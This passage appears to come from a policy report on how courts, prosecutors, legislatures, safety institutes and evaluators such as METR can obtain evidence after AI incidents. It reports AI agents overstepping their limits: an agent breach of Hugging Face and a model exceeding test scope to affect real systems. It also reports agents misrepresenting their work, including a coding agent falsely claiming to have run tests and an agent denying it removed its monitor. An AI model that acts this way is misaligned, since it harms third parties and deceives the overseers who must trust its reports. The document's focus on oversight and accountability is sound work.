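It is better to divide the work by company. Sector regulators should lead investigations of the business that used the AI, because they can establish and repair the harm fastest. A central body should have power over developers and be required to obtain their test results and run technical tests when a sector regulator asks. The EU AI Act already lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about a model. The United States has no equivalent, so an American bank examiner who traces a deceptive output to the model has to rely on another agency choosing to pursue it.

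## Getting evidence through courts and legislatures

When no regulator can question a model's developer, a lawsuit may still force the developer to hand over its files. Private plaintiffs, prosecutors and legislative committees can all compel evidence, whatever industry the developer's customers are in. How much of that evidence others see depends on who obtained it.

| | What it takes to start | What it can compel | Who normally sees the evidence |
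|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | An injury and a plausible complaint | Documents, data, testimony, inspection of systems | The parties' lawyers and experts, and the public if the case reaches trial |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor's decision to investigate | Documents and testimony | Prosecutors and the grand jury |
| Search warrant | Probable cause and a judge's approval | Whatever the warrant describes | Prosecutors and police |
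| Committee subpoena | A legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | The committee, which can publish it |

### Who has an injury to sue over

The leading US case on injury, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned false statements by software. The credit bureau TransUnion compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and flagged anyone who seemed to match. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a flag. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false flags in their files. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages, because no outsider had read the others' flags.

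On that reasoning, a customer whose coding agent falsely claims to have run tests can sue in federal court if the untested program then fails and costs the customer money. A customer who discovers the lie before the program fails has a weaker case, though many federal courts accept overpaying for a product as an injury. The programmer whom the GPT-6 Astra agent misled seems to have lost nothing personally.

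Hugging Face has a much clearer injury, but it does not appear to have sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN in July that the company didn't want to sue and, with about 200 people, didn't necessarily have the legal resources (Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). It instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' full execution traces, which record what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). California's computer crime law gives victims three years to sue, and in a lawsuit a judge could order OpenAI to hand over the traces.

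The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The suit was brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST claims as its loss the "dozens of hours" of staff time it diverted to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion.

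This theory has some support in California law. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy. But the organization must be responding to a threat to its existing mission, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. LASST would probably lose on this point in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group of doctors could not create standing by spending money to oppose a decision about an abortion drug.

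LASST must also show that OpenAI broke the computer crime law "knowingly". It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST must still prove what people at OpenAI knew, and a developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where it says it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 university shooting was planning (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The most useful fact for LASST is probably that OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, two days after taking the compromised server offline.

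OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit", and no judge appears to have ruled on it yet. LASST is seeking an injunction and legal fees, not damages. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that California's own suit covers the same events, so a court may still examine the intrusion if LASST lacks standing.

### Writing a complaint from the outside

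A plaintiff in federal court has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible before getting any of the defendant's records. For fraud, the complaint must also specify who said what, when, and why it was false. These requirements are hard to meet in a deception case because the proof that an agent lied is usually in the developer's logs.

Even a well-funded plaintiff can fail at this stage. A judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI for good because xAI's second attempt still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI *knowingly* obtained or used information from former xAI employees (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). Plaintiffs also have to choose their theory early. A group of programmers lost an appeal because they had not told the court they wanted to challenge what went into an AI system (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source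 Code Suit*). Someone suing over a coding agent should therefore plead both that the agent made false statements and that the company failed to warn about them.

LASST could write a detailed complaint because OpenAI and METR had each published a report on the intrusion on August 26. It drew on them for details such as its estimate that about 700 agents took part and METR's finding that some agents, in their reasoning, called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical". Voluntary reports help outsiders sue, which gives the next developer's lawyers a reason to recommend a shorter report.

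Sometimes the plaintiff already has all the evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian case about a bereavement discount, the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and another page of the airline's website contradicted it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation even though Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked. A small claims case like this is cheap and likely to succeed when a chatbot misstates a shop's own terms, but it won't show why the chatbot got the answer wrong or how many other customers it misled.

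False statements about the wider world are harder to sue over. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Walters could not show that the answer had harmed him.

### What discovery can reach

A case that survives dismissal normally moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Under the federal rules, a request must concern a claim or defense and be proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issue, the money at stake, the burden of complying and which side has better access to the information. The last factor favors plaintiffs suing an AI developer, because the developer holds almost all the records.

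Plaintiffs can demand documents and written answers, question witnesses under oath, and subpoena outsiders such as METR. They can also ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information. Those words support a request to run a saved copy of a model, which neither Alabama's subpoena nor the FTC's usual document demands clearly cover.

The most important ruling so far on AI records comes from the copyright cases that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI in New York. To learn how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, the news organizations first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details.

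OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that users had never agreed to let newspaper lawyers read them. The objection is serious because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote something. But District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He found that Wang had properly considered privacy, given the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the conversations. He also held that a judge doesn't have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Conversations that contained no copied articles could still matter, because they might support or weaken OpenAI's fair use defense.

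A plaintiff who claims that ChatGPT often misreports its own work could ask for a random sample of conversations on the same grounds. Keyword searches would work badly because a convincing false report reads like any other answer. The sample would have to include records of what the system did, because a conversation alone may show only that it claimed to have run a test.

### Protective orders and supervised review

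A protective order limits who can see sensitive evidence and what they can do with it. In the strictest category, usually only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and approved experts can see the evidence, not the plaintiffs themselves. Under the standard arrangement for source code in Northern California's federal court, experts review it on a computer without internet access in a locked room. They can take notes but can print only a limited number of pages.

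A developer could make a model available in much the same way, by hosting the version involved in an incident and letting the plaintiff's expert give it tasks. The order should also stop the developer's lawyers from reading the expert's instructions to the model, because they would reveal the plaintiff's strategy.

Supervised review has practical problems too. In the New York case, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on machines it controlled. In November 2024, its engineers erased search results stored on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, so the plaintiffs had to redo a good deal of work. OpenAI blamed a change the plaintiffs had requested, and the plaintiffs said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. Experts should be able to save their results where the developer can't alter them.

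Companies can also withhold communications with their lawyers, and they sometimes claim this privilege too broadly. In the social media addiction cases, a judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege (Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

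For AI incidents, the dispute is likely to be over the company's internal investigation. If lawyers commissioned it to prepare for litigation, the company may be able to keep it secret. Capital One tried to withhold a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach, but a judge ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. OpenAI could face a similar argument over CrowdStrike's work on the Hugging Face intrusion.

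### The chatbot-harm cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came close to a trial on a chatbot developer's responsibility for deception. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged, among other things, that the company's chatbots had presented themselves as real people, including a licensed therapist. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including one under Florida's deceptive practices law. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

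The families in Garcia's case and several similar ones agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. As a result, there will be no trial in Garcia's case to decide whether the company deceived Sewell or what its employees knew. Conway's ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs, although it doesn't bind other judges.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued on August 26, 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026, a California judge combined their case with 11 others for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026).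 The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over and barred discovery motions and challenges to the complaints until then.

Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and by early August he had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers expect four more suits, filed on October 14, to join (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

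Combining the cases has delayed the Raines' case, which was filed first. But Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that a single court will handle the pretrial work, so the families can share the cost of experts and question each OpenAI witness once. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs told the court to expect "terabytes" of electronic data. If discovery reaches that stage, the file could become one of the largest collections of OpenAI's internal safety records outside the company.

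The suits mainly concern dangerous advice and emotional dependence, so the records may contain little about agents that misreport their work. They should still be useful on how ChatGPT imitates human empathy and what OpenAI's tests showed about the effects. Discovery also applies to plaintiffs, and it can be painful for them. According to press reports in October 2025, OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. Some families may decide not to sue because of such requests.

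### How a private suit goes wrong

Many users can't get into court. OpenAI's standard US consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and prohibit class actions. An arbitrator usually allows much less discovery than a judge, and the public rarely sees the result. A customer who lost $40 to a false answer also has no financial reason to pay an expert to examine the model.

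Arbitration clauses generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the victim of an agent's break-in. The Supreme Court also held in 2002 that a customer's or employee's agreement to arbitrate doesn't stop a public agency from suing. Other companies may be unable to use OpenAI's terms to force arbitration. When ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had limited OpenAI's choice of cloud provider, Microsoft could not force their claims into arbitration, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

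Settlement is a bigger danger to an investigation. Protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy confidential evidence when a case ends. The next plaintiff then has to start again, and the developer can keep using a model with the same fault. Settling may still be the right choice for a grieving family, and no lawyer should advise a client against a good offer just so that the public can learn more.

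An investigator who knows of a relevant lawsuit should act before it settles. An attorney general can subpoena the records produced in the case from the developer, and another litigant can ask the judge to relax the protective order that keeps them confidential, which federal courts in California are fairly willing to do. A Florida law voids agreements to conceal a public hazard, though it is doubtful how far the law applies in federal court. Other states should adopt similar rules for AI products that have injured people, with an exception for trade secrets unrelated to the danger.

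A plaintiff who obtains the records can still lose the case over expert evidence. Federal judges admit an expert's opinion only if it is more likely than not that the expert used enough data and properly applied a reliable method. They often ask whether others can test the method and whether it has a known error rate.

Suppose an expert gives the Astra agent's migration task to a newer version of the model and finds that it lies in 30 of 500 attempts. OpenAI would object that the expert tested the wrong model under the wrong conditions, and a judge might well exclude the result. The same experiment on the original version, with the original instructions and tools, would be much harder to exclude. Results from techniques that look for signs of deception inside a network are easier to challenge, because researchers don't yet agree on how often these techniques are wrong. Plaintiffs should rely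 mainly on repeated behavior and use such techniques, if at all, as support.

Experts who use AI also have to check its output. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a Stanford professor's testimony about deepfakes because it cited nonexistent articles that GPT-4o had generated. An expert who uses a model to sort millions of chat logs should expect questions about the model's mistakes. In 2025 a federal rules committee proposed applying the tests for expert opinion to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

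### Suing in the European Union

The AI Act gives individuals a right to complain but no right to sue. Approved consumer organizations can sue on behalf of many consumers, because the Act is on the list of EU laws they can enforce in court. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which expressly treat software as a product. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. The disclosure rules are especially helpful in European countries whose courts have no equivalent of American discovery.

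The new rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. A family in the Raines' position might be able to use them if the product was sold after that date. A customer who lost money because of an invented refund policy would need to use consumer or contract law.

### Criminal investigations

Prosecutors have the strongest tools for getting evidence. A federal grand jury can subpoena documents and witnesses without probable cause, and a company can defeat the subpoena as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. A search warrant requires probable cause and a judge's approval, but the company gets no warning and no chance to decide what is relevant. Police could use a warrant to copy a model's weights, though they would need suitable hardware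 and software to run the model.

It is difficult to identify a crime when an AI system deceives someone, because most serious offenses require a person who acted intentionally, knowingly or at least recklessly. A company is normally guilty only through its employees or other people who act for it, and no US court appears to have treated an AI agent as such a person.

Willful blindness gives prosecutors a narrow way around this. They must prove that someone believed the wrongful conduct was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, and on the public evidence, OpenAI's failure to understand its agents' message board looks more like carelessness. A second intrusion of the same kind would be much harder to excuse, because managers would know what their agents could do.

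Criminal law works better against people who conceal an incident. Cruise admitted to a crime for sending investigators a false report, not for its car dragging a pedestrian. An executive who knowingly gave the FTC a false account of an AI agent's conduct could face charges without any dispute about what the agent intended.

At the end of July, Novak saw no indication of a criminal investigation into OpenAI's intrusions, though there may be one, since grand juries work in secret. Because of that secrecy, prosecutors generally can't share grand jury material with a civil agency without a judge's permission. A criminal investigation can also delay other inquiries. In the United States, a company has no right to silence, but its engineers do, and they are likely to use it if they fear prosecution. Where a crime is unlikely, civil investigators should usually question the engineers first.

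### Legislative committees

A congressional committee can investigate an AI company that hasn't broken any law. The investigation only has to concern a subject on which Congress could legislate, such as agents that lie to their developers. In September 2025, for example, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified about chatbots to a Senate subcommittee, well before any jury could have heard them.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. Many House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate chairs usually need the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote. Committees don't regard themselves as bound by attorney-client privilege, although they often respect it. Because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work, a committee can publish material that a court would keep under seal.

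Enforcing a congressional subpoena is slow. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can refer it for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. The chamber can instead file a civil lawsuit. A Senate subcommittee investigating Backpage, a classified advertising site it suspected of helping sex traffickers, subpoenaed the chief executive in October 2015. The Senate voted to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to comply that August.

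The subcommittee's January 2017 report cited internal records showing that Backpage had used an automatic filter to delete words suggesting that children were for sale, then published the edited advertisements. The company had described its moderation as a way of fighting trafficking. A committee could likewise compare an AI developer's safety claims with its internal messages. But House subpoenas expire with each Congress, so a company that received one in late 2026 could try to hold out until the new Congress begins in January 2027.

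Two legislatures obtained useful evidence about the 2026 incidents from officials rather than from OpenAI. California lawmakers learned at their August hearing that the state's emergency office did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. Emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament showed how OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went astray. Asking the agency that dealt with a developer is often quicker than subpoenaing the developer, but it only produces what the developer chose to tell that agency.

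Committees also have few engineers, and a five-minute round of questions is a poor way to establish what a log entry means. Members may be more interested in embarrassing a chief executive or helping a company in their district than in finding out what happened. A committee does better when its staff obtain the documents and interview engineers in private before the public hearing.

Legislatures can sometimes obtain evidence that a court has sealed. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee wanted internal Facebook documents that an app developer, Six4Three, had obtained through discovery in a California lawsuit. The judge there had sealed them. When Six4Three's founder visited London on business, the committee ordered him to hand over his copies and warned that he could face a fine or imprisonment. It published about 250 pages that December.

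## Working with safety institutes and outside evaluators

A legislative committee can obtain a company's internal emails, but it usually has nobody who can run the company's model and measure how often it lies. Most public officials with that skill work for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR do similar work outside government. Neither has a committee's power to compel a company to cooperate, so both need the developer's permission.

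### What the institutes are

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an act of Parliament. On the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute calls itself a research organization within a government department. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with their developers, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change that.

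The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress has told NIST to research AI and develop AI standards, but has not given it the power to inspect developers. CAISI instead relies on agreements with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, covering access to major models before and after release. In another field, a 2002 law gives NIST subpoena power to investigate serious building collapses.

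| Body | Legal basis | How it gets access to models | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Voluntary arrangements | No |
| US CAISI | Part of NIST | Voluntary agreements | No |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | The country's AI Basic Act | Cooperation with developers | No, but the science ministry can |
| EU AI Office | The EU AI Act | Formal requests and evaluations | Yes |
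| METR | Private nonprofit | Agreements with developers | No |

As of December 2026, no national safety institute appears able to compel evidence on its own authority. The EU AI Office can, but it is a regulator that also tests models.

CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an agreement because their weights are public. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, it needs OpenAI's consent.

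### Proposals for a British statute

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said legislation would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government has not passed such a law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill in 2025 that would have created an AI Authority and required companies to let auditors accredited by the authority examine their systems.

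In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, left this possibility open in an October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also recalled that Britain's early child labor laws achieved little because nobody could enforce them until the country created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The institute, by contrast, employs more than a hundred technical experts but has no law for them to enforce.

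### How a developer or its government can refuse

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

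*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration reversed its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is a tolerable delay for a research program, but it could ruin an investigation if the developer deletes logs in the meantime.

A British statute would only partly solve this. If Parliament had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, the company would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and might well have followed Washington's. Stan notes, citing Bloomberg, that earlier in the year the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A statute would help most with models already sold in Britain, because their developers would have British business to lose.

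### What cooperation can uncover

The British institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 produced evidence that investigators might never have obtained by subpoenaing existing records. Testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account on August 4. Because the institute ran the same task many times, it could measure how often the model misbehaved.

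The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so its own choices were part of what happened. This was its standard practice for such tests at the time, though it has since stopped. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) lists the institute among the organizations that reported incidents over the summer. An institute can supply the records of a test that went wrong, but somebody else should judge how it ran the test.

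Outside review can also lead a company to check its own work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

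Nobody had to prove a violation to get that result. An investigator with a subpoena can apply the same lesson by asking how a company searched its records, what it left out, and whether it used one of its own models to search.

Voluntary access can also cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, run between February 16 and March 16, 2026, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The October monitoring incidents also involved this kind of internal use, where consumer agencies have the weakest legal footing. But a developer that doesn't take part in such an exercise discloses nothing through it.

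### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, examines whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, and one part covers misaligned behavior. The report argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

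METR published its assessment of that part on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version. They saw material that the public had not, but they were judging Anthropic's description of its evidence, not the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

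METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

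An investigator cannot conclude from this that Claude reports its work honestly, because a model can mislead thousands of customers without coming close to causing a catastrophe. The reassurance will also weaken as models improve, since it depends on what the models could not yet do.

The missing examples are a more promising lead. An authority with compulsory process should ask for the internal report by name, along with the records behind those examples. California's SB 53 may help, because a developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must keep the full text for five years. The state would first have to establish that the risk report was published under the law.

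METR has since obtained much better access. On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

However, Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, and it used that right the next month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and to describe which important evidence it could not discuss.

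METR also remained willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's judgment was better informed because of the new access, though the redactions made it harder for anyone else to check.

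### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to explain things. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

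OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A spokesperson told the press that they had acted "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. Duball notes that one of the three confirmed that they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their reviews of the Hugging Face intrusion.

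Both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to brief evaluators may still send them something the company has not approved, and OpenAI has good reasons to control who receives user data or details of its security. But an employee trying to give a helpful answer may not know whether it counts as a leak. An investigator could test OpenAI's explanation by asking for its agreements with the evaluators, the rules on sharing, and the approvals for earlier transfers. If managers had routinely let employees share similar material, the dismissals would seem much harder to justify.

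Whatever the merits, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. SB 53 does little to reassure them because it doesn't protect disclosures to a nonprofit. A covered employee who believes a developer is misleading its evaluators would be safer going to the attorney general. Agreements with evaluators should state which topics staff may discuss freely.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement that would make outside review a normal part of AI development. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to adopt internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of the company's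 board would then evaluate the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe these steps as voluntary.

The original accord had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

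No statute or contract with penalties backs the accord, although its text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the steps into law. Until then, a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a critical report breaks only a promise. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see one another's logs.

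The accord also came largely from the companies. Duball reports that people familiar with the drafting told Semafor that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version. External audits can still be useful. Listed companies have used outside auditors for their accounts for more than a century, and these audits became much more useful once the law required them and set rules on the auditors' independence.

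The accord could still help an investigator in two ways. The FTC or a state could demand the reports that auditors will write. The FTC could also bring a deception case against a developer that publicly misdescribed its auditor or its controls, provided the claim mattered to customers. It has brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Privacy Shield, a voluntary framework for transferring personal data from Europe.

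### Whether institutes should have compulsory powers

People who want to keep testing voluntary worry that developers would be less candid if institutes could penalize them. A developer might currently let an institute test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and its engineers may mention problems that no rule obliges them to report. If the institute could fine the developer based on what it learned, lawyers would sit in on the calls. Companies would probably write down less and answer only the exact questions asked.

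This worry is well founded for routine testing, but developers also benefit from that testing because the institutes give them skilled work for free and some public credibility. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company that values this help would have reason to keep cooperating even if the law also allowed an authority to demand records after an incident.

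Without such a law, the company under investigation decides how far the inquiry can go. This is acceptable when everyone wants to find a flaw before release, but much less so after a model has deceived people, because the company's interests have changed and it may face lawsuits. OpenAI might still offer an institute a saved copy of the agent that lied about removing its monitor. If it offered a newer version instead, CAISI could decline to test it but could not require OpenAI to provide the saved copy.

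Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. But the point about authority is right, and it sets METR apart from a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't send away.

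Banking also suggests that companies can be candid with supervisors who have the power to demand information. Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential, and under US law a bank can show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. An AI developer that gives an incident analysis to an institute has no such specific protection and may fear that a plaintiff will obtain it.

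### Letting a regulator compel and an institute analyze

The better design gives the legal powers to a regulator and the technical work to an institute. After an incident, the regulator would order the company to keep its logs and the exact version of the model involved, then demand access to both. It would give the institute written questions, such as whether the model still denies removing a monitor when testers repeat the original task. The institute would report its results and how uncertain they are, and the regulator would decide whether anyone had broken the law.

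The institute would have to keep this work separate from its voluntary testing. It should not pass on what a company told it in confidence before the incident, although the regulator could demand the same facts from the company directly. Where possible, different staff should handle the two kinds of work. The company could correct factual errors in the analysis and ask the regulator to keep trade secrets out of the public version, but it should not be able to redact the regulator's copy. If the institute's own test caused the incident, the regulator should choose other experts.

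Parts of this design already exist. The EU AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and South Korea's law lets a ministry demand evidence and call on the country's institute. In the United States, the FTC could obtain records under its consumer protection powers and pay CAISI to analyze them, since federal agencies can buy expert services from one another. CAISI staff would have to accept the FTC's confidentiality rules. In Britain, the ICO could demand logs containing personal data and ask the AI Security Institute to help read them.

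Those arrangements would not cover every case. If the Astra agent's logs contained no personal data and its lie affected no customer, neither the FTC nor the ICO could easily justify demanding the logs. For such cases, Britain would need a statute that named a regulator, applied to deception inside a developer and required the institute to assist, and the US Congress would need to pass a similar one.

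Developers may not trust the barrier at first, especially in a small institute where the same few people understand a given model. Sharing the work between CAISI and the FTC would also add expertise but little independence, because both are subject to political pressure from the White House. An institute should therefore have the right to publish its technical findings after a fixed period, with a note of anything the regulator removed.

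## Securing the evidence and testing for deception

Once a regulator has the power to demand an AI company's records, its first job is to make sure the company keeps them, because the company may delete logs in a routine cleanup and no later test can recover them. The regulator's experts can then work out what happened and try to reproduce the model's behavior.

### What disappears and what it can prove

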